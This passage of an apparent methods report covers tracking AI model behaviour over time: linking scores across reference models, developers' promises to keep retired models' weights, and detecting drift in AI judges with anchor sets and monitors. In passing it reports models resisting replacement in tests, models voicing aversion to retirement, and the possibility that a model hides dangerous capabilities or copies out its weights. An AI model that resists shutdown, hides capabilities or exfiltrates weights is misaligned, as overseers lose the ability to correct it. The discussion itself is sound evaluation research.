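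Win rates can't be added. If B beats A on 80% of prompts and C beats B on 80%, adding the two 30-point leads over 50% would give C an impossible win rate of 110% against A. On the Bradley-Terry scale, each 80% win rate is a lead of about 1.39, and the sum of 2.77 gives a predicted win rate of 94%. This prediction may still be off, since Xu and colleagues found an error of 4 points in a comparison made through a third model.

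If C appears while A still runs, the best test of the link is to compare A and C directly on the new prompts. Suppose the direct comparison gives 5 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the linked estimate is 7 points with a standard error of 2.1. If the two estimates come from separate answers, their difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.6, so they are compatible. A difference of 6 points would suggest that one of the assumptions had failed.

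An evaluator can keep the chain short by running the same open-weight model on every set of prompts. Any two hosted models are then two links apart, however many versions came between them, and the standard error stays near 2.1 points. This works better for absolute rates than for win rates, because newer models may come to beat the open-weight model almost every time. It also relies more on the differences carrying over from one set of prompts to another, since the two sets may be years apart.

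A published chart should show where one reference replaced another and give the linked change with its own error. An evaluator who needs a 5-point change to reach two standard errors must keep the standard error to 2.5 points or less, which allows only two links of the size used here. To add a third, the evaluator needs larger overlap runs. The alternative is to start a new series with B as its first version.

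## What developers have promised about keeping old models

An evaluator who has lost access to a reference model can regain it only if someone has kept the weights and is willing to run them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and in early 2026 it gave outsiders access again to one retired model. Other developers' positions are less clear.

### Anthropic's commitments of November 2025

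In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it puts to "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It does not define "significant internal use" or say what would happen to the weights if the company failed.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also write a post-deployment report and store it with the weights. For this report, staff interview the model about its development, use and deployment, and try to draw out any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences or to publish the report.

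A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced mostly neutral remarks about retirement and a few requests, including requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page. If Anthropic asks every model the same questions, the transcripts could form a small series for comparing models, though outsiders could use them only if Anthropic released them.

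Anthropic gives four reasons for the commitments. The first is safety, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it took what Anthropic calls concerning actions when the scenario left it no other option. The second is that some users value a specific model even after a more capable one appears. The third is research on past models, especially comparisons with modern ones. The last, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

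The research reason is the one that matters for comparisons over time, but storing weights only partly addresses it. In its current developer documentation, Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date.

The commitments also mention only weights, not the system prompt, sampling settings or serving software. If the change that Huang observed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026 came from the serving software, no one could tell from the stored weights alone how the model behaved in either month.

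### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the claude.ai app can still talk to it, and others can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. In its retirement interview, the model asked for somewhere to share its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit.

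For an evaluator, API access is much better than access through an app, because an app can add its own instructions before each question. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so evaluators can use it to compare models over more than two years, including on prompts that nobody had thought of when it was new.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users loved it and researchers found its character unusual. Those are sensible reasons for a first exception, but its unusual character makes it an odd reference model. Differences between Opus 3 and a current Claude might reflect that character more than a trend across the versions between them.

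Anthropic made no commitment to do the same for other models. By late November 2026 it had retired six more since Opus 3, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was sceptical, saying the line between philosophical caution and marketing was getting blurrier. Whatever the motive, outsiders can put new questions to Opus 3, which would otherwise be unavailable to them.

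### OpenAI and the campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows that a company can reverse a model's retirement under pressure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users could keep the model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these users had needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's manner. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

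Campaigners' demands have since shifted from keeping access to GPT-4o to obtaining its weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the change. A petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Another, from February, called for OpenAI to release the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, and had 472. The gap suggests that most supporters wanted their assistant back and few were thinking of research.

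In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked for an open release of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence or, failing that, a public promise not to delete the model. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy in its own August 2024 assessment.

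This argument has two weaknesses. The same assessment rated the model a medium risk for persuasion, which matters because seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. The assessment was also made about seven months before the version the coalition wants, so it does not cover whatever OpenAI changed in between.

On 7 October 2026 a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release of GPT-4o. OpenAI would adopt a policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's trained weights under a suitable licence, but keep its training data, training methods and internal tools private. Others could then run the model, so OpenAI would no longer have to serve it. Four days later, 量子位 wrote that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign.

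A proposal like this has to specify which version of GPT-4o it means. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. That version may be the most interesting one for research on flattery, and an archive with only the March 2025 version would miss it. Anthropic's promise to keep "all publicly released models" similarly leaves open whether it covers an update that Anthropic quickly withdraws.

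Selecting an old model in an app does not guarantee that it will answer, either. In September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described this as a safety mechanism. That may have been reasonable, but anyone testing how GPT-4o responded to distress would have recorded another model's answers.

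In *Request for Transparency Regarding GPT-4o Deprecation Process*, a developer posting as Lify asked OpenAI whether it keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. Lify wanted disclosure, not access, and also asked for a minimum record of each major model's behaviour and known limitations before its retirement.

OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, so it must keep the weights of at least some retired models. But an offer to "some" customers through a sales team is not a commitment to preserve every model, and OpenAI could withdraw it without breaking any promise. The lawsuits may give OpenAI another reason to keep GPT-4o, since American courts generally expect a company to preserve evidence relevant to a pending case, though that would not give researchers access to the model.

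### Models released openly, and duties to keep documents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published old weights. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk described the latter as the company's best model of the previous year. The Grok-1 files contain the model as it stood before the further training that turned it into a chat assistant. They are therefore of little use to someone who wants to know how often the Grok that people talked to in 2023 flattered them or refused their requests. The Grok 2.5 files include that later training and suit such a comparison much better.

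Meta and Google released the weights of many Llama and Gemma models from the start. An open release of old Claude models looks less likely. In July 2026, Anthropic was the only major laboratory that had not signed an industry letter on open weights, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). This is fairly weak evidence about what the company will do with models several years old.

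Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets the same period for keeping earlier versions of a model's documentation. A later evaluator can learn from these records how a model was built and what its developer reported about it, but can't use them to get the model's answer to a new question.

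### What each kind of preservation allows

"Preserved" can mean anything from stored on a disk in a vault to available for anyone to download. For a researcher, the main difference is who can give the model new prompts.

| Grade | What a researcher can do | Promises and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | Nothing for now, but later access remains possible | Anthropic promises this for all released models; the GPT-4o coalition asked for it as a minimum |
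| Software to run them stored too | Nothing for now, but restarting the model is far easier | Anthropic's commitments do not mention it |
| Use by the developer's staff | Ask the developer to run new prompts, and trust the results | Possible at Anthropic, but not promised to anyone |
| Use by outsiders on request | Run new prompts, on the developer's terms | Opus 3 through the API; OpenAI's paid capacity, in some cases |
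| Public download | Run new prompts indefinitely, and study the model's internal workings | Grok 2.5, Llama, Gemma; proposed for GPT-4o |

Weights are useless without the model's architecture and the code that runs it, but it is easy to forget to keep these too. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on what promises to preserve models achieve, uses the phrase in its title to mean keeping all three. Anthropic may well intend the same, since it says that its commitment preserves its ability to make past models available again, but it could easily state this explicitly.

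If a developer reopens an old model, or runs prompts on it for an outside evaluator, the evaluator should repeat some of the earliest prompts to check that the model still behaves as it once did. This works without direct access to the model, as long as the developer returns the complete replies.

For planning, only the last two grades help an outside evaluator, and both access arrangements in the fourth row depend on the developer's continuing consent. It is therefore sensible to assume that a closed reference model will become unavailable on its retirement date. If an evaluator does get access after that, they can check the linked series by giving the old model the newer prompts it never answered.

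### Objections to keeping the weights

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström accepts the research reason as fairly uncontroversial but argues that Anthropic should not have made its promise, because a promise to keep all weights forbids a developer from destroying a dangerous model. He notes that tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities, partly because a capable model might hide them. If a developer discovers after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, he argues, it should be able to destroy the model quickly, because a thief could steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one could copy them out.

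One of Häggström's readers replied that the developer could move a dangerous model to an offline facility, where safety researchers could study how the danger arose, and set a date for permanent deletion. *Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's worry fairly compelling and suggests a promise with exceptions for safety. Its author thinks such a promise would also be more believable, since few people would expect a company to honour an absolute one in an emergency.

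The risk of theft seems to be a sound objection to an unconditional promise to keep old models, but a much weaker one to keeping most of them. A developer's newest models are usually its most capable, and their weights have to be on working servers, so an offline copy of a weaker predecessor adds little to what a thief could gain. Still, the risk is real. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

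An exception for safety would disadvantage evaluators, because a developer may most want to destroy the model whose values people most want to understand. Its stored answers would survive, which is another reason to collect many of them early.

Another objection is that storing a model's weights, though harmless, may not do the model any good. *Model weight preservation* asks who or what would benefit, if AI systems can have interests. The candidates include the model as an abstract pattern, a particular machine running it, and a single conversation, which may pass through several machines. The essay compares weights to DNA. If somebody keeps your DNA and later uses it to create a person with a happy life, you have not survived, and that person's happiness does not make up for harm done to you. Unlike DNA, weights encode psychology, but the author argues that this makes no difference, because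 a perfect double of you in a distant galaxy would also share your psychology without helping you survive.

The same doubt weakens the safety reason for the promise. If a model concludes that a stored copy has nothing to do with its own survival, the promise gives it no reason to stop resisting shutdown. Developers could train models to want their weights kept and then satisfy that wish, but the essay notes that they could equally train models to want two and two to make four, which is satisfied whatever developers do.

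The author nevertheless supports the commitments, mainly as a precedent for treating AI systems with some care and for avoiding irreversible acts. This argument doesn't affect the research reason for keeping old models, because an evaluator needs something that behaves as the old model did, whether or not it is the same subject in any deeper sense. But a developer's reason for keeping a model does affect what it saves. A company concerned with the model's welfare might keep only the weights and an interview, while one concerned with research would also save the system prompts and serving software.

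### Objections to retiring models at all

Storing a model's weights costs little compared with serving the model. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with the number it offers. Each model needs chips kept available even when almost nobody is using it, and engineers have to keep old code working as hardware and other software change.

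That is a good reason to stop offering an old model to everyone at full speed, but a weaker reason to refuse occasional access. If a developer opened each retired model to researchers for one week every quarter, it would need the chips for four weeks, or about 8% of the year. The engineering work would shrink by much less, since somebody must still make the model run each time. But researchers can tolerate slow replies and a queue, so the developer could use less efficient software.

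Tessera and Janus (2025), who founded Anima Labs, a research group that opposes retiring models, propose in *On Deprecations* that developers let others keep old models running. They argue that software maintenance accounts for most of the cost. They suggest that Amazon's cloud service could host an old Claude for customers who pay in advance for dedicated machines, and that a foundation could take over any remaining burden. Citing the cost of serving the general public does not adequately answer this proposal. The proposal's weakness is that the developer would have to trust someone else to protect its weights and trade secrets.

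Tessera and Janus object to retiring a model even when the developer keeps the weights. They define retirement as ending the public's ability to use a model privately, and they point out that being able to bring a model back is different from doing so. They argue that the working relationships and communities people build around a model dissolve in its absence, and that switching it on again years later would not restore them. They also fear that repeated retirements teach later models to see developers as adversaries, because accounts of how earlier models were treated end up in the training data.

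*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) restates Anima Labs' case against retiring models. Starlight calls the essay unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed it. According to the group's data, many models express strong aversion to their own retirement, especially older Claude models, and newer ones express significantly less. Starlight does not find the decline reassuring, because she suspects that newer models are adapting to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them.

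A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic trained for it. The company said in its 2025 commitments that part of the remedy for resistance to shutdown was to train models to relate to retirement more positively. A calmer answer could reflect a real change in the model's preferences or only a change in what it reports, and the interviews alone aren't enough to determine which. Anthropic also concedes that context and a model's level of trust in the company may bias its interviews.

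Starlight's claim about newer models is a comparison of values over time, which is harder to test once models are retired. Her essay opens with a passage in which Claude Opus 4 describes recoiling from the thought of ending. Anthropic retired that model in June 2026. Anyone who suspects that the question's wording prompted this answer can still reread the transcripts, but can no longer ask Opus 4 a more neutral question through Anthropic's ordinary service.

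## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Suppose an evaluator reports each year the share of an assistant's answers that a judge flags as flattering. The figure was 12% last year and is 15% this year. Between the two reports, the provider replaced the assistant with a new version, and the evaluator had to replace the judge. Either change could have caused the rise.

### Four scores instead of two

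*S*(model, judge) is the share of a model's answers that a judge flags. Two models and two judges give four scores. The published series contains only two of them, but in this invented example the evaluator has also collected the other two.

| | Old judge | New judge | Effect of changing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| New model | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Effect of changing the model | −2 | −3 | |

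The series runs from the top left score to the bottom right one, a rise of 3 points. Yet both judges flag the new model less often than the old one, the old judge by 2 points and the new judge by 3. The assistant seems to have become less flattering, and the series rose because the new judge is stricter.

There are two ways to split the published change into a model part and a judge part. Changing the model first and then the judge gives

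[*S*(new, old) − *S*(old, old)] + [*S*(new, new) − *S*(new, old)] = −2 + 5 = 3,

where each bracket names the model and then the judge. Changing the judge first gives

[*S*(old, new) − *S*(old, old)] + [*S*(new, new) − *S*(old, new)] = 6 − 3 = 3.

Both sums are correct, but they give the model a different share of the change, −2 or −3. The 1-point difference between them is the interaction:

*S*(new, new) − *S*(new, old) − *S*(old, new) + *S*(old, old) = 15 − 10 − 18 + 12 = −1.

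An author who needs one figure for each part can average the two splits, which gives −2.5 points for the model and +5.5 for the judge. Printing all four scores is better, because readers can then see that the model's score moves in the same direction under both judges.

The extra scores take little work if the evaluator has saved the old answers, since each judge only has to score one more set. They also measure the judge part more precisely than the model part, because both judges score the same answers. With 1,000 answers from each model, and a new judge that flags everything the old one did and some more, the judge part on the old model is 6 points with a standard error of about 0.8, while the model part under the old judge is −2 points with a standard error of 1.4. The evaluator would need about 2,000 answers from each model to put the model part two standard errors from zero, and about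 4,200 to do the same for the interaction.

A small judge part may only be the variation between runs that Ayyagari measured in pinned judges. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found similar variation with GPT-4.1. The total score moved by about one point between two identical runs on 500 prompts, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. So a one-point difference or a few reversed verdicts doesn't prove that the judge changed. The total can also stay steady when the judging does change. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, many individual outcomes changed but the total barely moved.

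### What an interaction means

An interaction means that the effect of changing the judge depends on which model's answers it scores. In the invented example, this could have a harmless cause. Suppose 24% of the old model's answers and 20% of the new model's are actually flattering. If the old judge flags half of the flattering answers, the new judge flags three quarters, and neither flags any others, this gives exactly the four scores in the table. Both judges understate the true improvement of 4 points, and the old judge understates it more because it is less sensitive.

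This interaction disappears when the flag rates are compared as ratios. For either model, the new judge flags 1.5 times as many answers as the old judge, and both judges flag a sixth fewer answers from the new model than from the old one. The ratios are therefore worth checking before looking for a deeper explanation of a small interaction in percentage points.

A large interaction is more serious. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a cautious prompt stops models from giving overconfident medical answers when important information is missing. It compared two prompts instead of two model versions, but the arithmetic is the same. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but by only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers. The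 interaction was therefore 11.6 points, nearly as large as the smaller estimate. Doctors who reviewed a sample found that GPT-5.4-nano caught every unsafe answer but correctly cleared only 55% of the safe ones, so its larger estimate isn't necessarily the better one.

An interaction between judge and model can also reverse a conclusion. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety on open-ended questions when a judge from its own provider scored the answers, but near the bottom under other providers' judges. Once the scores were adjusted for each judge's overall strictness, the advantage for GPT-5.5 alone was no longer statistically significant, though a same-provider effect remained across the panel. An evaluator who switched to a judge from the tested model's own provider could therefore record an improvement in safety that would not appear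 under any other judge.

Changing the judge doesn't always matter much. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how well AI systems for robots and other machines understand physical risks, had two other judges rescore saved answers from five models, and no model's score moved by more than 1.5 points. On one of the benchmark's two tracks, though, the two replacements had different effects. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered all five scores by between 0.9 and 1.2 points, which is almost a pure judge part with no interaction. Gemini 3.7 Flash raised three scores and lowered two, which changed the order of three models that were already close. The average size of the change was about one point for both judges, so the average alone doesn't show this difference.

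If the two judges disagree about the direction of a change, no calculation can show which is right. Someone has to read the answers they disagree on, or have people label them.

### When some of the four scores are missing

Often the evaluator can fill in only three of the four cells, or two. This table uses the same invented numbers.

| What has survived | What the evaluator can calculate | What stays unknown |
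|---|---|---|
| The old answers, but not the old judge | A model part of −3 under the new judge, and a judge part of +6 on the old answers | Whether the old judge would have agreed |
| The old judge, but neither the old answers nor the old model | A model part of −2 under the old judge, and a judge part of +5 on the new answers | Whether the new judge would have agreed |
| Only the two published scores, and an anchor set that both judges scored | An estimate of the judge part | Whether the judge part is the same on the models' own answers |
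| Only the two published scores | The total change of +3 | How much of it belongs to the model |

The situation in the top row is probably the most common, because providers retire judges as they do other hosted models, and it is fairly easy to handle. If only a random sample of the old answers remains, the same calculation works with a larger error.

The missing score can be estimated from the other three, but the estimate depends on how the change of judge is assumed to affect the scores. If the change adds the same number of points to both models' rates, the old judge would have flagged 12 + 15 − 18 = 9% of the new model's answers. If it multiplies both rates by the same factor, the figure is 12 × 15 / 18 = 10%. A report that includes such a figure should label it as an estimate.

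When the old answers are lost as well, human labels can link the old judge's scores to the new judge's. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so anyone who switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have reported a steep decline in writing that had not happened. Sunkavalli then compared each judge's scores with human scores on 100 of the essays and subtracted the average difference from the judge's scores. This reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, and in 95% of simulated deployments the remaining error was within 13 points. The two judges don't have to be available at the same time, as long as each has scored the essays once.

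All of these calculations require the evaluator to know that the judge has changed. But a provider can alter a hosted judge without saying so, and then nobody would think to fill in the four cells. An anchor set helps detect such a change.

### Building an anchor set

A score depends on both the answer and the judge. If the answers are the same as last year's, any change in their average score beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge. Changes in the tested model can't affect this score, because the model never writes new answers to the anchors. Here "judge" also covers its instructions, settings, serving software and answer parser. An anchor set detects a change in any of these, but doesn't show which one changed.

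The human labels never change, so the gap between judge and humans changes by exactly as much as the judge's own score. This makes the labels less essential for detecting a change in the judge, but they show whether it has moved towards human opinion or away from it, and they make possible the correction that Sunkavalli used.

Exam boards have long done something similar with human examiners. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes "trend scoring", in which examiners rescore some answers from an earlier exam. The boards choose equal numbers from each score level, follow the original distribution, or mix the two. Equal numbers suit an anchor set because a judge can become stricter with poor answers and more generous with good ones. Zhang and Yang (2026) found this pattern in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* when they replaced Gemma 3 with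 Gemma 4 as a judge of research proposals. A set of only weak proposals would have shown that the new judge was stricter with those, but not that it was more generous with strong ones.

Donoghue and Sgammato also warn that using scores to select the anchors can make a judge appear to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose an examiner gives every answer a 1 or a 2 by tossing a coin, and someone picks 90 answers that got a 2 and 10 that got a 1. When the examiner scores them again, about half get each score, so the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the examiner appears to have become stricter. Real judges are much less random, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever someone uses noisy scores to choose the anchors. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid the error by comparing the later scores with a second scoring from the first occasion. For an AI judge, the evaluator can choose the anchors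 by their human labels, or discard the scores used to choose them and run the judge again to set the baseline.

Borderline cases are the most useful for detecting a changed judge. In *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, four judges scored 45 planted answers, including six with a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four put every planted answer in the right range, but on real answers any two of them gave exactly the same score only 53% to 64% of the time. Scores on an anchor set of such obvious cases could stay the same while the judge changed how it scored everything in between. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends about 100 items by default, with 60% typical cases, 30% near a boundary between labels and 10% unusual ones.

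Adding extra borderline cases to the anchor set makes it worse at measuring how much a change of judge shifts the model's score. Suppose a new judge differs from the old one only in flagging an additional fifth of borderline answers. If 60 of 200 anchors are borderline, the new judge flags 12 more of them, and the flagged share rises by 6 points. If only 5% of the model's ordinary answers are borderline, the flagged share of those answers rises by just 1 point. Subtracting 6 points from the model's flagged share would then create a false improvement of 5 points. Before using anchors to correct a score, the evaluator should weight each type of case by how common it is among the model's own answers.

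The anchors should also come from the same kind of material as the test. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores on the Brazilian essays by 13% of the scale but raised them by about 3% on average across Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays. The scoring instructions and scales also differed, so language may not be the cause. A correction calculated from one collection would still have shifted scores in the wrong direction on the other.

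Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five judge replacements that Sunkavalli studied. The smallest, which shifted scores by 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 well-spread anchors. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, used 300 answers to choose its judge, 100 for each of three types of task, balanced across models and score levels. It also measured how well human labellers agreed with each other, which is useful for anchors because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree among themselves.

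Finally, the anchors should be secret. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how exam organizers mix answers already scored by experts in with the rest, so that examiners don't know which ones are checks. An AI judge should likewise get the anchors in the same format as everything else it scores. A hosted judge's provider receives the anchors at each rescoring, but the evaluator can still keep them off the public internet and never send the human labels.

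### Li's monitor

An evaluator who compares models once a year can rescore every anchor before each round and compare each new score with the old one. Companies that score a product's answers every day have a harder problem, because they test for change repeatedly and each test can raise a false alarm. Li (2026) proposes a method for these companies in *Who Drifted*.

In Li's setting, a cheap judge scores every answer the product gives, and a strong judge scores a sample of them. The main monitor raises an alarm when quality seems to have fallen. A second monitor uses the anchors to check the strong judge in five steps.

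1. Collect *k* answers with human ratings before monitoring starts, and convert all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Have the strong judge score them. For each one, calculate the gap *g* = (*y* − *h* + 1) / 2, where *y* is the judge's score and *h* the human rating. A gap of 0.5 means they agree, and a higher one means the judge is more generous. The average gap is the baseline, *q*.
3. After every few live answers, pick one anchor at random, have the judge score it again and calculate its gap.
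4. Keep two running products that both start at 1. Multiply one by 1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*), so that it grows if the judge has become harsher. Multiply the other by 1 + *λ*(*g* − *q*), so that it grows if the judge has become more lenient. (Li's text appears to swap these two directions, but this is how the formula works.)
5. Raise an alarm when any product reaches 2*R*/*α*, where *R* is the number of qualities the judge rates, each with its own pair of products, and *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm.

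The number *λ* is like the size of a bet that the judge has changed. The program sets it using only earlier gaps and keeps it small enough that no product can become negative. If the judge has not changed, *g* equals *q* on average, so each multiplication leaves the product the same on average. The chance that a product ever reaches a value *c* is then at most 1/*c*, however long the monitoring goes on. With five qualities and *α* = 10%, there are ten products and the threshold is 100. Each product has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm among the ten is at most 10%.

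For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.1 lower. The formula halves differences, so each gap falls to 0.45. With *λ* at its maximum of 2, every anchor multiplies the product for harshness by 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1, and the product passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the judge scores one anchor for every five live answers, that takes about 245 live answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so a real alarm would usually take longer.

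The last part of the method combines the two monitors. A judge that becomes harsher will also make the product's answers look worse, so the main monitor may raise its alarm before the anchors do. Li therefore adds a guard window of *W* answers and allows three verdicts:

- "None", if neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge", if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does or within *W* answers after it, or if only the anchors raise one.
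- "System", meaning the product, if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet for the next *W* answers.

If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because Li considers the main alarm untrustworthy once the judge has changed. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out a change in the product. It means the team should stop relying on the series and fill in the four cells.

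### What Li found

Li tested the method on two public collections of about 1,500 texts with human ratings, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 texts, with a change after the 300th, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The results here use 200 anchors, one for every five texts. The guard window was 300 for the stricter instructions.

| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistants' answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
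|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The product got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A more lenient model replaced the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge got stricter instructions (in half the runs, the product also got worse) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The 60 out of 60 result is limited evidence because every run tests the same change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a different random selection of texts each time. This change was also unlikely to produce the verdict "system", because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge mostly gave higher ones.

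The stricter instructions are a fairer test, since they told the judge to choose the lower score whenever it was torn between two. Here the guard window made a real difference. With a window of 50, Li's method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of the 120 runs on assistants' answers, and with a window of 300 it did so in 10. The price is that the team has to wait for 300 more answers before it can blame the product. (Li's abstract gives the result for summaries as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results contain 120 runs.)

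Too few anchors can lead a team to the wrong conclusion. When Li used 50 anchors, one for every 20 texts, and made the judge much harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The distorted scores triggered the main monitor long before the anchors could show that the judge had changed. A team therefore needs more anchors if its main monitor is more sensitive.

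Li also tried what the paper calls the usual industry practice, a rolling test of the same anchor scores at the 5% level, repeated after every new score. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistants' answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. Li's own method raised false alarms in 3%.

These are ratings of general quality, so the error rates may not carry over to judgments of honesty or flattery. The streams were also simulated from stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score and the baseline had no error. A live judge's scores vary between runs. If the baseline is slightly too high or too low by chance, the evidence against an unchanged judge will keep growing and may eventually set off a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this risk.

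### When the anchors mislead

Anchors can leak into a new judge's training data. If the judge has learned the human labels, it will match them on the anchors but may do no better on other answers. It would be worse if the judge had learned its predecessor's scores, because its anchor scores would then stay the same while it scored everything else differently. Zhang and Yang found that a newer Qwen judge recognized 29% of the public research proposals in their study, while the previous version recognized 12%. They don't take this as proof that the proposals were in the training data, and they call it their weakest finding. An evaluator can guard against leaks by keeping some anchors in reserve and using them only when the judge officially changes. If scores shift on the reserved anchors but not on the regular ones, the regular ones have probably leaked.

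Anchors can become less representative over time, even if they are kept secret. After a few years, the tested model may write longer answers or flatter users in ways that no anchor does, and a judge could start scoring those answers differently while still scoring the anchors the same. Zhang and Yang compared judge shifts on 48 anchors with shifts on a larger pool of proposals. For one pair of Qwen judges, the shift was 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on the pool. For Gemma, it was 0.30 on the anchors and only 0.11 on the pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. The anchor shift was in the right direction in all three cases, but its size would have been a poor basis for correcting the series in the Gemma and GPT cases.

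Li's monitor can also miss a change confined to one topic, because it averages anchors across all topics. If a judge became stricter about flattery only in political conversations, the average would move very little. Tracking each topic's anchors separately would reveal this sooner, but each topic would need enough anchors of its own.

Adding new anchors from the current model's answers every year keeps the set relevant. The old anchors should stay, since only they connect the current judge with the earliest one. The evaluator should report each year's batch separately. New anchors also need new human labels, and Li notes that the human standard may have changed since the first batch. If it has, disagreement between the judge and the old labels may mean only that the labels are out of date.

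## Replacing the judge with a newer version

A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, even within one family of models. Evaluators often assume it will be stricter, or simply better, but because the direction varies, they can't correct for every replacement by subtracting the same amount. Of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays, two made the judge more lenient and three made it stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the essays 45 points more than Sonnet 4 did, before the 133-point drop with Sonnet 4.6.

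A newer judge can also be stricter about one quality but not another. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 as reviewers of finance and accounting papers. GPT-5 scored every paper lower for correctness than GPT-4o did, by an average of 1.74 points for the finance papers, but the overall score for the finance papers did not change.

### Three version changes tested on frozen proposals

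Zhang and Yang tested the assumption of strictness under tighter control. They took 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, for which they had human reviewers' ratings and lists of confirmed flaws. They had an older and a newer judge from each of three open-weight families score the proposals. The weights, prompt and settings stayed fixed, so no provider could have changed anything between the two sets of scores. They also preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, analysis code and planned tests for each stage before any judge produced output for that stage.

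Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The table gives shifts measured in standard deviations of the judges' scores.

| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the wider pool | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88, then 3.17 | 37% |
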